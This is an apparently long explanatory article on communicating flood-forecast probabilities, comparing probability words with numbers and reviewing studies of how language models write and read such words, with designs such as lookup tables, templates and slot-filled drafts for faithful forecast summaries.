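The best argument for words is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. Budescu and colleagues point out that the IPCC's authors often disagree about a probability, and that a vague term covers the disagreement. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat round numbers such as 50 as approximate but expect a number such as 52 to be exact. By that logic, "24%" may look more exact than it is, given a sampling error of about six points.

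For the river, this is a reason to explain the number rather than remove it. The IPCC may have no agreed probability to report, but the ensemble has produced one. "12 of 50 forecast runs" shows where the 24% comes from and that it rests on only 50 runs. "Unlikely" is vague, but its vagueness is unrelated to the sampling error, because the word would be just as vague if the service had run the model 5,000 times.

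Words also have social uses. Someone who thinks a friend's shares have a 50% chance of losing value may say "a small probability" to soften the news. Dhami and Mandel describe several such uses, including protecting a forecaster's reputation. These uses mostly benefit the sender, and a faithful summary shouldn't pursue them.

### The case for numbers

Dhami and Mandel conclude that precise numbers are better whenever the decision matters. Part of their case is that receivers want them. Most people prefer to send words but to receive numbers, a mismatch that researchers call the preference paradox. The other reasons concern what people can do with a number:

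- **Telling risks apart.** Most people have no more than about ten probability words of their own, and they tend to read the words for very small chances as much larger ones.
- **Combining forecasts.** When two sources both call an event "likely", people tend to count the sources and become more certain. Given two numbers, they tend to average them.
- **Checking the record.** A service that issues "24%" can later find out how often floods followed. A service that issues "unlikely" first has to decide what it meant.

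The effect on trust is less clear. Forecasters lose more credibility when an event happens after they called it "unlikely" than after they gave it a 20% chance. Collins and Mandel replicated this result, but it reversed when the event did not happen and disappeared for high-probability forecasts. If a service's 24% flood forecasts are well calibrated, no flood follows about three times out of four. Saying "unlikely" instead of "24%" would then make the service look slightly better most of the time, but worse after a flood.

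Some readers struggle with numbers. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser cite a study in which about 30% of German and American participants couldn't say whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 was the biggest risk. But Dhami and Mandel found little evidence that words help such people, because those who are good with numbers also understand probability words better. It is more useful to choose an easy format and keep to it. Readers can easily compare "12 of 50 runs" today with "5 of 50 runs" tomorrow, but given "1 in 4" and "1 in 10", they may think the second risk is bigger because 10 is bigger than 4.

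Dhami and Mandel are much less keen on ranges. Some people take the upper end of a range to be the correct value, and others act only on the lower end. In one experiment, nearly half of the participants who saw a range postponed their decision so they could get more information, although waiting was costly and they already had a best estimate.

These problems are a reason against the most obvious compromise for the river, which is to print "unlikely (10–29%)", following WMO's scale. That range defines the word and is not part of the forecast, but a reader could easily take it for the uncertainty in the 24%. The range would stay the same however many runs the service used. When the system supplies a single probability, the number beside the word should be that probability.

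Mandel co-wrote several of the experiments that the review relies on, so the review does not assess them independently. Budescu, whose group started this line of research, still recommends giving words and ranges together because different readers like different forms. Both sides agree that readers do badly when they get only the word. A summary that uses both should put the number first, because Dhami and Mandel report that forecasters lose more credibility after a miss if they wrote "unlikely, 20%" than if they wrote "20%, unlikely".

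### Do readers make better decisions?

Most of these studies measured what number people had in mind, but *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, 2016) tested what people do with computer-generated text. In a game, 442 players used four weeks of rain and temperature forecasts to choose which of two places to send an ice-cream seller, and said how confident they were in each choice. The game then drew the weather at random from the forecast probabilities. Confident players won more money when they were right and lost money when they were wrong.

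Some players saw graphs, some saw text and some saw both. Two rule-based programs generated the text. One used the WMO's terms, so a 30% chance of rain became "possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and turned the same forecast into "Mainly dry with sunny spells".

Players scored 81 on average with graphs, 101 with text and 118 with both. Scores with both were statistically significantly higher than with graphs alone, but not than with text alone. Players who had only text were the least confident (66%, compared with 79% for graphs and 84% for both), even though they scored higher than those who had only graphs. Nearly all of the improvement came from women, whose average rose from 61 with graphs to 114 with text, while men did about equally well with every version.

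The experiment supports adding text to a chart, but it doesn't show whether words or numbers work better, because neither program wrote a plain percentage. A good score in a game is also weak evidence that a summary is faithful. Players did about as well with "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which leaves out the 30% chance of rain, as with the WMO terms. The missing information may not have mattered for selling ice cream, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

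*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021), a summary of research on numbers in weather forecasts, reports that a figure such as "30% chance" helps people tell when precautions are needed and when they aren't. It also helps them understand the forecast and makes them trust it more. These benefits extend to a broad range of users and don't depend on higher education. Much of this work compared forecasts with and without an uncertainty estimate, so it is stronger evidence for giving the odds than for expressing them in numbers rather than words.

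Joslyn adds that the number has to suit the decision. For the barrier crew, that means the chance of passing 4.0 m rather than the 90% interval.

### Choosing and testing a wording

A service can choose the form in a few steps and then test it on its own readers:

1. **See whether the system gives a probability.** If it does, put that number in the sentence. If it doesn't, say that the odds are unknown, as Kent did with "possible", and don't let the language model supply a figure.
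2. **Decide whether a word is needed.** If so, put it after the number, take it from one named scale and use it in the same way in every forecast.
3. **Write each candidate for two different days.** One forecast should be above the reader's threshold for acting and the other below it.
4. **Show each test reader only one text.** Somebody who has just read "24%" will remember it when they come to "unlikely".
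5. **Ask for numbers and a decision.** Readers give their best, lowest and highest estimates of the chance of flooding. They then say whether they would put up the barrier, knowing what it costs and how much damage it prevents.

The test readers should come from the people who will use the summary. The forecasters know the scale too well to stand in for them. Language models can't stand in either, because most of them assign a higher probability to "unlikely" than people do.

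Take three candidates for the river:

- "The river is unlikely to pass flood level."
- "There is a small chance that the river will pass flood level."
- "There is a 24% chance that the river will pass flood level (12 of 50 forecast runs)."

Step 3 can show, before anyone recruits readers, that a wording may not change when the forecast does. On WMO's scale, "unlikely" also covers the 10% forecast. "A small chance" would stay the same too if the service used it for everything below 33%, the range Juanchich gives for "a small probability". Only the third wording changes, to "a 10% chance" and "5 of 50". That leaves the two unchanged wordings and two versions of the third to test, so 100 readers would give 25 for each of the four texts.

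The readers' estimates show how far each text leads them from the system's probability. The service should check the spread of these estimates as well as the median, because a median of 24% can come from answers that range from 5% to 60%.

The decisions can be turned into money. Let *a* be the share of readers who would put up the barrier when the system gives 24%, and *b* the share who would do so at 10%. If the two forecasts are equally common and any one of these readers might be in charge, the average cost per forecast is

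$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[20{,}000a + 24{,}000(1-a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[20{,}000b + 10{,}000(1-b)\right] = 17{,}000 - 2{,}000a + 5{,}000b$$

Here are some invented results:

| Wording | Would act at 24% | Would act at 10% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 20% | 20% | 17,600 |
| "a small chance" | 60% | 60% | 18,800 |
| the percentage | 80% | 20% | 16,400 |

If the service tested only the 24% forecast, "a small chance" would look much better than "unlikely", because three times as many people make the right decision with it. When the 10% forecast is included, "a small chance" does worst. The percentage does best because people can respond differently to the two forecasts. It would no longer do better than "unlikely" if more than 44% of its readers also put up the barrier at 10%, and the summary might then need to explain what the number means for the decision.

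With 25 readers per text, this test can find only large effects, because a share near one half has a standard error of 10 points. It would probably detect a gap like the one between 91% and 58% in the treatment example, but a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. If two wordings differ by that little, the service can keep the one that states the system probability, since an editor can check it against the ensemble without asking readers.

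## How language models turn a distribution into words

A service that asks only for a plain-language summary lets the language model choose the probability words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how nine models make that choice. The strongest model ordered the chances almost perfectly, but none of the nine reliably showed in words how certain an estimate was. The result about certainty is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers phrased the question and scored the answers.

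### One hundred simulated forecasts

Each simulated forecast was a Beta distribution with a mode and a value *k*, the amount of evidence behind the estimate. The researchers combined ten modes from 5% to 95% with ten values of *k* from 50 to 950, then pasted 100 samples from each of the 100 resulting distributions into the prompt.

At a mode of 25%, 90% of the distribution lies between about 16% and 37% when *k* is 50, and between 23% and 27% when *k* is 950. A faithful summary would use the same likelihood word for both forecasts but different words for certainty. The difference would matter to the flood-prone town, which puts up its barrier when the risk reaches 20%. The chance that the true risk is below that threshold is about one in six under the wide distribution and practically zero under the narrow one.

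The models chose likelihood phrases from the seven on the IPCC's scale, and certainty phrases from seven that run from "completely certain" through "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" to "completely uncertain". The example prompt gives no numerical meaning for any of them. The forecasts appeared in six scenarios: a catastrophic flood, cancer, a severe allergic reaction to pain medication, a bet, restaurant tips and sightings of the northern lights. With ten temperature settings and ten repetitions, each model gave 60,000 answers.

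### Order and variety

Consistency is how often a model's repeated answers to the same prompt match. It means little on its own, since a model that answers "somewhat certain" to every prompt is perfectly consistent.

The main score checks order. Take any two forecasts that a model described with different words. The model gets one point if the stronger word went to the forecast with the higher value, half a point if the values are equal, and nothing otherwise. The value is the mode for likelihood words and *k* for certainty words. The researchers average the points over all such pairs, then lower the result if the model left some words unused:

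$$\text{score} = \text{average points per pair} \times \frac{\log(\text{number of words used})}{\log 7}$$

They call this calibration, but "ordering score" is a better name because the measure doesn't use outcomes. A model that used "unlikely" for every chance below 50% and "likely" for every chance above it would put no pair in the wrong order, but would score only 0.36. The maximum score is 0.56 with three words and 0.83 with five.

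| Model | Likelihood: order | Likelihood: consistency | Certainty: order | Certainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
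| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Six of the nine models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the table is a poor guide to what large commercial models can do.

Changing the setting from floods to restaurants changed most models' scores, but not in any consistent direction, and high stakes made no systematic difference. The setting hardly affected GPT-5.4. Raising the sampling temperature made most models less consistent but slightly improved their ordering scores. The researchers think the ordering scores rose because the models used rarer words more often, which raises the score.

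### How accurate were the likelihood words?

GPT-5.4 always used the same word for the same mode and chose words further up the list as the mode rose, although it had to work out the mode from the samples.

A model can put its words in the right order and still use words that don't fit the probabilities. For example, it could call a 5% chance "about as likely as not" and save stronger words for higher chances. To check the fit, the researchers compared the modes with the middle of the range that published scales give to each chosen word. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most of the other models by 24 to 41. Each word covers many probabilities, so even someone who applied the IPCC's ranges perfectly would be off by about 6 points, which means GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as these words allow.

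That perfect user of the IPCC's scale would get a lower ordering score than GPT-5.4. The IPCC reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for chances below 1% and "virtually certain" for chances above 99%, but every mode in the test lies between 5% and 95%. Correct use of the scale therefore involves only five of its seven phrases and scores at most 0.83. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.96, so it must sometimes have used all seven, applying both extreme phrases to chances they don't cover. In a flood bulletin, calling a 5% chance "exceptionally unlikely" would understate it at least fivefold.

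It is unclear whether the models' words were generally too strong or too weak. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report a negative average signed error for all nine models and conclude that the models overstate likelihood. That follows if they subtracted the word's value from the mode, but if they did the reverse, the words were too weak. The paper doesn't specify the order of subtraction. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, whose average signed error was only one point.

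### Why the certainty scores were so low

No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty words. Telling the models the mode and *k* outright didn't improve any score, so the researchers concluded that the difficulty was putting known quantities into words rather than working out the statistics.

However, a program that picked one of the seven phrases at random would score about 0.50, because its pairs would earn half a point on average and it would use every phrase, avoiding the penalty for unused ones. All nine models scored lower, mostly because they used so few phrases. GPT-5.4 still came first when the researchers removed the penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain its lead. Scores also depended on the list of phrases. With five phrases instead of seven, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.96 to 0.79 on likelihood, and no model scored above 0.24 on certainty.

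Using few phrases was partly reasonable, because the distributions in the test were all fairly narrow. The widest has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with 29 if every probability from 0% to 100% were equally plausible, so a careful writer wouldn't call any of these estimates "completely uncertain".

*k* also doesn't measure spread exactly, because estimates near 0% or 100% have less room to vary. A mode of 5% with a *k* of 150 has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while a mode of 45% with a *k* of 250 has one of 3.1 points. Under scoring by *k*, a model would lose the point for calling the 45% estimate less certain, even though that estimate's samples are more scattered. When the researchers scored the same answers by variance (the square of the standard deviation), GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

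Some of that rise may come from a confusing question. The example prompt defines uncertainty as uncertainty in the predicted risk, but all ten versions of the instruction ask about the uncertainty of the event, with wording such as "how uncertain the event is". A flood with a 50% chance is as uncertain as an event can be, even if the 50% is known exactly. Variance also tends to be largest near 50%, so a model that described the event's uncertainty rather than the estimate's would do better under variance scoring without using the spread.

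All nine models kept to a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the distribution's spread. A better model might learn to vary its phrases, but the town would also need to agree on what each one means numerically. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a "somewhat certain" estimate could be off by 2 points or by 10.

### Describing a list of values

The river summary needs a slightly different skill, because the model has to describe how many peaks in a list are above 4.0 m. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a task of this kind. One question lists the heights of 20 specimens, and the model has to complete a sentence about whether another specimen will measure below 99. The five options run from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights are below 99, so "likely"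 and "maybe" are both defensible.

GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four of the researchers' measures but fell well short of perfect on most. One measure tested whether its words stayed in the right order as the questions called for more confidence. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on it by choosing the same word every time, and its score fell steeply on a stricter version that didn't count such answers as correct. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step clearly improved its score on only one of the four measures.

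GPT-4 is an old model, and GPT-5.4's likelihood scores suggest that newer models are much better at this. The loophole still matters when testing a summary writer, because a model that always writes "unlikely" will pass if every test forecast lies between 15% and 30%. The test set should therefore include forecasts that clearly require different words.

### From words back to numbers

Models also have to read probability words, for instance when one model shortens a bulletin that another has written. Tang and colleagues asked models to assign probabilities to 17 phrases and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 phrases and GPT-3.5's on 11. Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' university about the later journal version, puts the number at 13. GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people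 than the more capable GPT-4, so upgrading a model doesn't guarantee a better match. Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while the reader assumes about 65%.

Models also don't follow an official scale by default. European Commission guidance uses "common" for side effects that 1% to 10% of patients get. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what the word meant, and the average answers ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%. A flood service that has adopted WMO's terms should therefore expect a model to use them in their everyday sense unless the prompt defines them.

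Petridis and colleagues tested how consistently 19 models translate between numbers and words. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word and asked for a number. On average, GPT-5.5's answer differed from the starting number by 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's differed by 6.6. Given how many different values GPT-5.5 used, less than 2 of its 4.5 points were unavoidable. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50.

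Even GPT-5.5's average error could change the town's decision. If one model converted a 24% forecast into a word and another converted that word back into 19.5%, the forecast would fall below the threshold for the barrier.

The models attached higher numbers than people did to positive words such as "likely" as well as negative ones such as "unlikely". The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The upward shift was about 2 points larger for negative words, but that difference could be chance. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier without removing the upward shift, and it confused some of the smaller models. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano produced an argument that "impossible" meant a 90% chance.

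If models write words the way they read them, this shift would make their summaries understate the odds to human readers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that models overstate the odds, and this conflict is another reason not to rely on their claim until somebody has checked the sign. Models may also simply write these words differently from how they read them. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) found in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* that models were unreliable at producing such expressions in controlled stories. The meaning of the words can shift again when a model describes its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that GPT-4o's "very likely" best fitted a probability of only about 36%.

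### When the model has its own view

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether what a model has learned about an event, correctly or not, affects how it interprets words such as "unlikely". The prompts had the form "Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today", and ten models had to say how probable Sonia thought rain was.

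When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched typical human answers better than the average individual did. A second test used general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. The answers should have stayed the same because the speaker's words did, but the six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. For the word "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points.

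A model can also change the certainty stated in its source when it writes. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines on two passages with the same structure, each calling a finding "probable". One finding was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. The other was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, and ChatGPT mentioned only a "possible link".

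ChatGPT's headline is an unfaithful summary because the passage said "probable" in both cases, even though most readers will agree more with the headline about vaccines than with the passage. A model biased toward the view that a certain river never floods might weaken a 24% forecast in the same way, and the town could not tell whether the weaker wording came from the model or the ensemble.

How worried a patient sounds can also affect the number a chatbot gives for a word like "rare", though it shouldn't change what the word means. Jackson and colleagues varied how serious the medical condition was and how anxious the patient sounded, and this significantly changed the number in 33 of 40 combinations of chatbot and word.

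### A fixed table of words

The simplest remedy is to have a short program, rather than the model, choose the word. The program looks up the system probability in a fixed table and gives the model the finished phrase, such as "24% (unlikely)". The same probability then always gets the same word. Kejriwal wants future models to achieve this consistency by themselves.

The IPCC's scale needs two repairs before it can serve as the table. Its ranges overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and the program should use the narrowest range that fits. An ensemble of 50 is also too small to support the most extreme phrases. If no run reaches 4.0 m, the share is 0%, which the scale would call "exceptionally unlikely". But a flood that no run shows might still deserve a probability of 1–2%, so "very unlikely" is safer. For the river, the table becomes:

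| Runs above 4.0 m, out of 50 | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | very unlikely |
| 5–16 | unlikely |
| 17–33 | about as likely as not |
| 34–45 | likely |
| 46–50 | very likely |

A single run can now change the word. A flood is "unlikely" with 16 runs above flood level and "about as likely as not" with 17. Sampling error alone will often move the count across such a boundary, so the number has to stay beside the word to show how little has changed. The table stops the model from adding variation of its own, but it can't make readers attach the right number to a word.

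Newer models may need this help less. The most recent model in these studies is GPT-5.5, and stronger ones have come out since. A table is still worth having because it takes almost no effort and stays the same when the service changes models. An editor can also check the word against the table without judging whether it sounds right.

The summary should describe spread with a number or a range rather than with words from a table, because readers have no shared scale for phrases such as "somewhat certain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' two estimates would then read "25%, probably between 16% and 37%" and "25%, probably between 23% and 27%", and readers could see which is firmer. The river summary can say "a 24% chance, though another 50 runs could easily have given 18% or 30%". The range needs a clear label, because the summary also contains an interval for the water level, and readers could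 easily confuse the two.

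## Preparing the input and drafting the text

With a lookup table, the language model has one less decision to make. A program can also calculate the figures, choose what to include and insert the numbers into the sentences, so a service has to decide how much of this work to leave to the model. At one extreme the model does none of it, which is how computers wrote forecasts before language models existed.

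### Forecasts written by rules

*Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* (2011) describes SumTime-Mousam, a program that turned numerical weather data into marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs. A meteorological company used its output as first drafts, which human forecasters then edited. One draft reads "Partly cloudy becoming overcast with light rain around midnight."

SumTime-Mousam, a program that writes weather forecasts, follows rules its developers wrote after studying human forecasts alongside the data behind them. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) report that forecasters preferred different words for the same data and sometimes meant different things by the same word. The program therefore avoided words that only a few people used or that people interpreted differently. "By midnight" was safe because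 nearly everyone took it to mean 00:00, according to *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, an account of the work by the software company Arria. An evaluation suggested that forecast users preferred the program's texts to human ones, partly because of the wording.

A preference for clear wording shows that a language model trained to imitate human forecasters may also learn their inconsistencies. It isn't evidence that rules can describe an ensemble well, and the sample forecast contains no probabilities.

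Rules still have practical advantages over language models. They always produce the same text from the same data, and a fault stays fixed once it is repaired. In *Linguistic Descriptions for Automatic Generation of Textual Short-Term Weather Forecasts* (2014), one meteorologist gave 45 computer-written forecasts an average score of 4.35 out of 5. The developers fixed the faults found in this assessment and had the same meteorologist assess 45 new texts. Changing a language model's instructions is riskier, because a change that fixes one sentence can alter others that were fine.

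### Calculating the figures

Each of the 50 river runs is a curve of water levels over several days, and somebody has to reduce the curves to the few figures on the town's list. Calculating daily chances first can lose the chance for the week. Suppose that 5 of the 12 flooding runs pass 4.0 m on Tuesday, 4 on Wednesday and 3 on Thursday. The daily chances are 10%, 8% and 6%, all well below the 20% at which the town puts up its barrier, but the chance for the week is 24%. A language model given only the daily figures can't reliably work out the weekly one. Adding the daily figures works here, but it would count a run twice if the river stayed above 4.0 m for two days.

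Even an average can go wrong. Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues built a system that writes weather reports from hourly forecasts, which they describe in *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (2025). Their forecast for Da Nang, Vietnam, has the wind at 358° in one hour and 7° in the next, both almost exactly from the north. The plain average is 182.5°, a wind from the south. Their code avoids this by averaging the sines and cosines of the angles:

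$$\bar\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\left(\overline{\sin\theta},\ \overline{\cos\theta}\right) = 2.5^\circ$$

Instead of using a fixed script, the language model can work directly from the raw values or write and run its own script. Recent models are good at both, and a script written on the spot can answer a question nobody planned for. But somebody should check each new script, whereas the service can test a fixed one thoroughly and then use it every day.

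### How much data should the model see?

A short input is easier to check than a long one. Sukhorukov and colleagues give their model daily and six-hourly figures, but leave out the hourly table for forecasts of five to ten days because they think large tables distract the model. In their Da Nang report, the model picked out a day with 130.8 mm of rain. However, they didn't publish a scored comparison with the full hourly table, so the benefit of leaving it out is unproven.

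*Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* goes further and proposes giving the model just three numbers about an outcome instead of dense weather data. They suit systems such as Clyfar, which rate how plausible each outcome is:

- **Possibility** is the plausibility of the outcome, from 0 to 1.
- **Ignorance** is 1 minus the possibility of the most plausible outcome. It is high when the system finds little support for anything.
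- **Conditional necessity** measures how far the outcome stands out from its alternatives. For the most plausible outcome, it is 1 minus the runner-up's possibility divided by its own.

In one of the paper's examples, a "moderate" risk of severe thunderstorms has a possibility of 0.75 and the next most plausible outcome has 0.20. Ignorance is therefore 0.25, and conditional necessity is 1 − 0.20/0.75, or about 0.73. A faithful sentence might be "A moderate risk is clearly the most plausible outcome, but confidence in the system's guidance is limited."

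The proposal is promising because an editor can check a sentence against three numbers much faster than against a weather map. The paper mentions preliminary work with far fewer invented statements but gives no figures. A language model could easily report a possibility of 0.75 as "a 75% chance", although the paper's conversion formula gives a probability of only 45%. The input should therefore label every number with what it measures, and include the converted probability if the summary needs one.

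The river forecast already has probabilities, so its short input can be the figures on the town's list. But a model can't report a pattern that the script removed. If the runs fell into two groups, one peaking near 2.8 m and the other near 4.3 m, the median and interval wouldn't show the split. The script can check for such patterns and add a line to the input when it finds one.

### Choosing what to mention

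Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherSyn*, tested what happens when nobody tells a model what to cover. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 6,344 sets of weather maps, each paired with a human-written forecast for one of 31 US cities. Given the maps for one moment, the model writes a report on the next four days.

They then compared the subjects the model covered with those in the human reports. With no list of subjects in training or in the prompt, the average match was 16%. The match was highest for pressure systems (46%) and fronts (43%), but only 2% for temperature and 1% for wind. With a list for each day in both training and the prompt, the average match rose to 94%. It was only 12% for a model trained with lists but prompted without one.

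The lists came from the human reports, so the 94% mostly shows that the model follows instructions, not that it could choose well by itself. The low scores suggest that it couldn't. This is a good reason to put the town's list in every prompt for the river. Otherwise, a model trained on thousands of flood bulletins may cover what they usually mention and leave out the interval.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a report adds claims that aren't in the human forecast or omits claims that are. The best versions of WeatherSyn scored 0.59, just behind Google's much more general Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.60. Experts ranked each of the two first for factual consistency in 29% of the reports they checked.

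These scores can't measure faithfulness, because WeatherSyn predicts the weather and describes it in one step. If it writes "rain on Tuesday" and the human forecaster didn't, the model may have predicted badly or worded a good prediction badly, and there is no separate forecast to show which. A river service that keeps its ensemble separate from the system that writes the text can distinguish the two faults.

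### Three ways to write the flood summary

The service now has its figures, its list of contents, and the word "unlikely" from the lookup table. The remaining step is to turn these into sentences.

**A fixed template.** Staff write the text once, and a program fills in the values:

> The river is unlikely to pass flood level (4.0 m) at the town gauge from Monday to Friday, with a 24% chance (12 of 50 runs). Half of the runs peak below 3.1 m, and 90% peak between 2.2 m and 4.6 m. Another 50 runs could easily have given 18% or 30%. The river model was developed without data on frozen ground.

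This text is dull, but it covers the whole list. The number of flooding runs can only be 0 to 50, so staff can print all 51 versions of the line about the flood and read them before the first bulletin goes out. They would notice, for instance, that the template prints "0%" when no run floods, which sounds more certain than 50 runs can justify. The template can't handle cases nobody planned for. For example, it has no sentence for runs that fall into two groups until somebody writes one. A service with several audiences or languages also has to maintain a template for each.

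**A model writing around locked slots.** The model writes the sentences but has to use a named slot wherever a value belongs:

> There is a {chance} chance ({runs_above} of {runs} forecast runs) that the river will pass its flood level of {flood_level} at the town gauge {period}, which makes a flood {word}. Half of the runs peak below {median}. If you are planning for high water, look at the top of the range: 90% of runs peak between {low} and {high}. {limits}

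A program then fills in the slots, so the text begins "There is a 24% chance (12 of 50 forecast runs)". Because the model doesn't type the numbers, it can't mistype them. It can write one version for the barrier crew and another for shopkeepers, and both will contain the same figures.

Slots keep the digits correct, but the model can still write a wrong or misleading sentence around them. If it writes "the river floods above {median}", the program will print 3.1 m, even though the median is not the flood threshold. The model can also play down the risk by writing "only a {chance} chance", or add its own figure, such as "about one in four", outside the slots. A program can reject drafts that contain digits or number words outside a slot, but a rule that catches all slanted wording, such as "only", is harder to write. Small grammatical errors, such as "a 18% chance", also get through.

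The service also has to decide whether to give the model the values when it writes. A model that has them can adapt the text to the day, but somebody has to check the wording every day. Without them, the model writes a template, which may be the best compromise for many services. It can write 20 templates in advance, staff can check them once, and the bulletin can vary without a new risk each morning.

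**A model writing freely from the raw values.** The model gets the 50 peaks and a request for a short summary. Here is an invented example of what can go wrong:

> The river should peak at around 3 m this week, well below flood level. In a few scenarios, heavy rain raises it above 4 m, so residents near the water should check for updates.

This is the most pleasant of the three to read and the least faithful. "A few scenarios" refers to 12 of the 50 runs, nearly a quarter. It presents the median as a prediction, "comfortably" has no basis in the ensemble, and the rain isn't in the data. The reader gets neither the probability nor the interval, and would probably leave the barrier in storage.

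A strong model with a detailed prompt would usually do much better. The small model that Singh and colleagues trained also writes freely, and it followed its input closely on the few quantities they scored. But any sentence in freely written text can be wrong in a new way, so somebody has to check all of it. Free writing is more useful for exploring. A forecaster can ask the model what is unusual about today's runs, confirm the answer with a script, and then add it to the input of a safer design.

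For one town with one gauge, few methods improve on the template. Slots become worthwhile when the service produces text for several groups of readers or has many different things to describe.

### Linking each claim to its source

The program that fills the slots can also save a record of where each value came from:

| Slot | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| chance | 24% | runs that peak above 4.0 m, divided by all runs |
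| median | 3.1 m | middle of the 50 peaks |
| low, high | 2.2 m, 4.6 m | 5th and 95th percentiles of the 50 peaks |
| word | unlikely | lookup table, row for 5–16 runs |
| limits | "18% or 30%" | standard error of the share, about 6 points |

A record of the value behind each phrase, together with the gauge, the period and the time of the forecast, lets an editor trace "24%" back to the 12 runs behind it. Creating the record takes almost no extra work if the program does it while filling the slots. Reconstructing it later from finished text is much harder, because someone has to guess which value each phrase refers to.

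The alternative is to have the language model list the evidence for its summary, as Sukhorukov and colleagues do. Ordinary code first collects an hourly forecast and the normal values for the month. One language model then writes a summary, three to five keywords, a short "proof" that lists the supporting data, and a warning if conditions are dangerous. The proof should support every keyword. A second model adapts the style for a particular audience, under instructions not to change any facts.

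This design can handle claims that don't correspond to a single value, such as "a cooling trend", and a meteorologist can read the proof quickly. But the same model writes the claim and the evidence, so the same error can appear in both. The design also calls for changes in air pressure as evidence, but the paper doesn't list pressure among the hourly inputs, so a model that complied would have to invent those changes.

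Sukhorukov and colleagues tested the system on four cities in October 2025 and reported no false descriptions, but two of their own examples contain errors. The summary for Manila describes the daily maximum temperatures as "slightly below" normal and, in the same sentence, as "a mild warm anomaly". They attribute the keyword to unclear thresholds, but no threshold makes below-normal temperatures a warm anomaly. For Da Nang, the model wrote that "over 130 mm" of rain had been "recorded" on 23 October. The figure matches the data, but the data were a forecast. The proof repeats the 130.8 mm correctly, so it doesn't expose the mistake.

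The system doesn't yet use ensembles. Sukhorukov and colleagues plan to add the median, the spread and the share of runs above a threshold, so that a keyword could read "heavy rain [40–60%]". They also want programs to check the text against the tables. With both additions, the design would come much closer to what the river service needs.

### Explaining what happened in a simulation

A summary can report every number correctly and still give the wrong reason for them. This mistake is easy to make when summarizing simulations, because people run them to find out why things happen, and a language model's training data contains plausible explanations for almost any result.

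*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* discusses simulations in which many individuals follow set rules. It warns that a language model's stories about these individuals may sound convincing without matching the rules the program executed. For example, a model might write that families left a district because they feared floods, when the log shows that they moved under a rule about rent. The review recommends checking such stories against the logs. Its warning comes from discussions among the reviewers rather than from experiments, and only one of the 22 studies they examined in depth focused on using a language model to interpret results.

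*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* is about language models that play the people in a simulation, but one of its concerns also applies to models that narrate the results. It uses the term "physics washing" for cases where a rigorous simulation lends undeserved credibility to a poorly tested component. Someone who trusts the 50 river runs will probably also trust an explanation printed beside them, even though the runs did not produce it.

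Weather forecasts are simulations too, and a language model can read too much into their output. In a report for Chennai, in southern India, Sukhorukov and colleagues' model inferred a "frontal passage" from a wind shift and a drop in temperature. Nothing in the input identifies a front, and fronts rarely reach a city so close to the equator.

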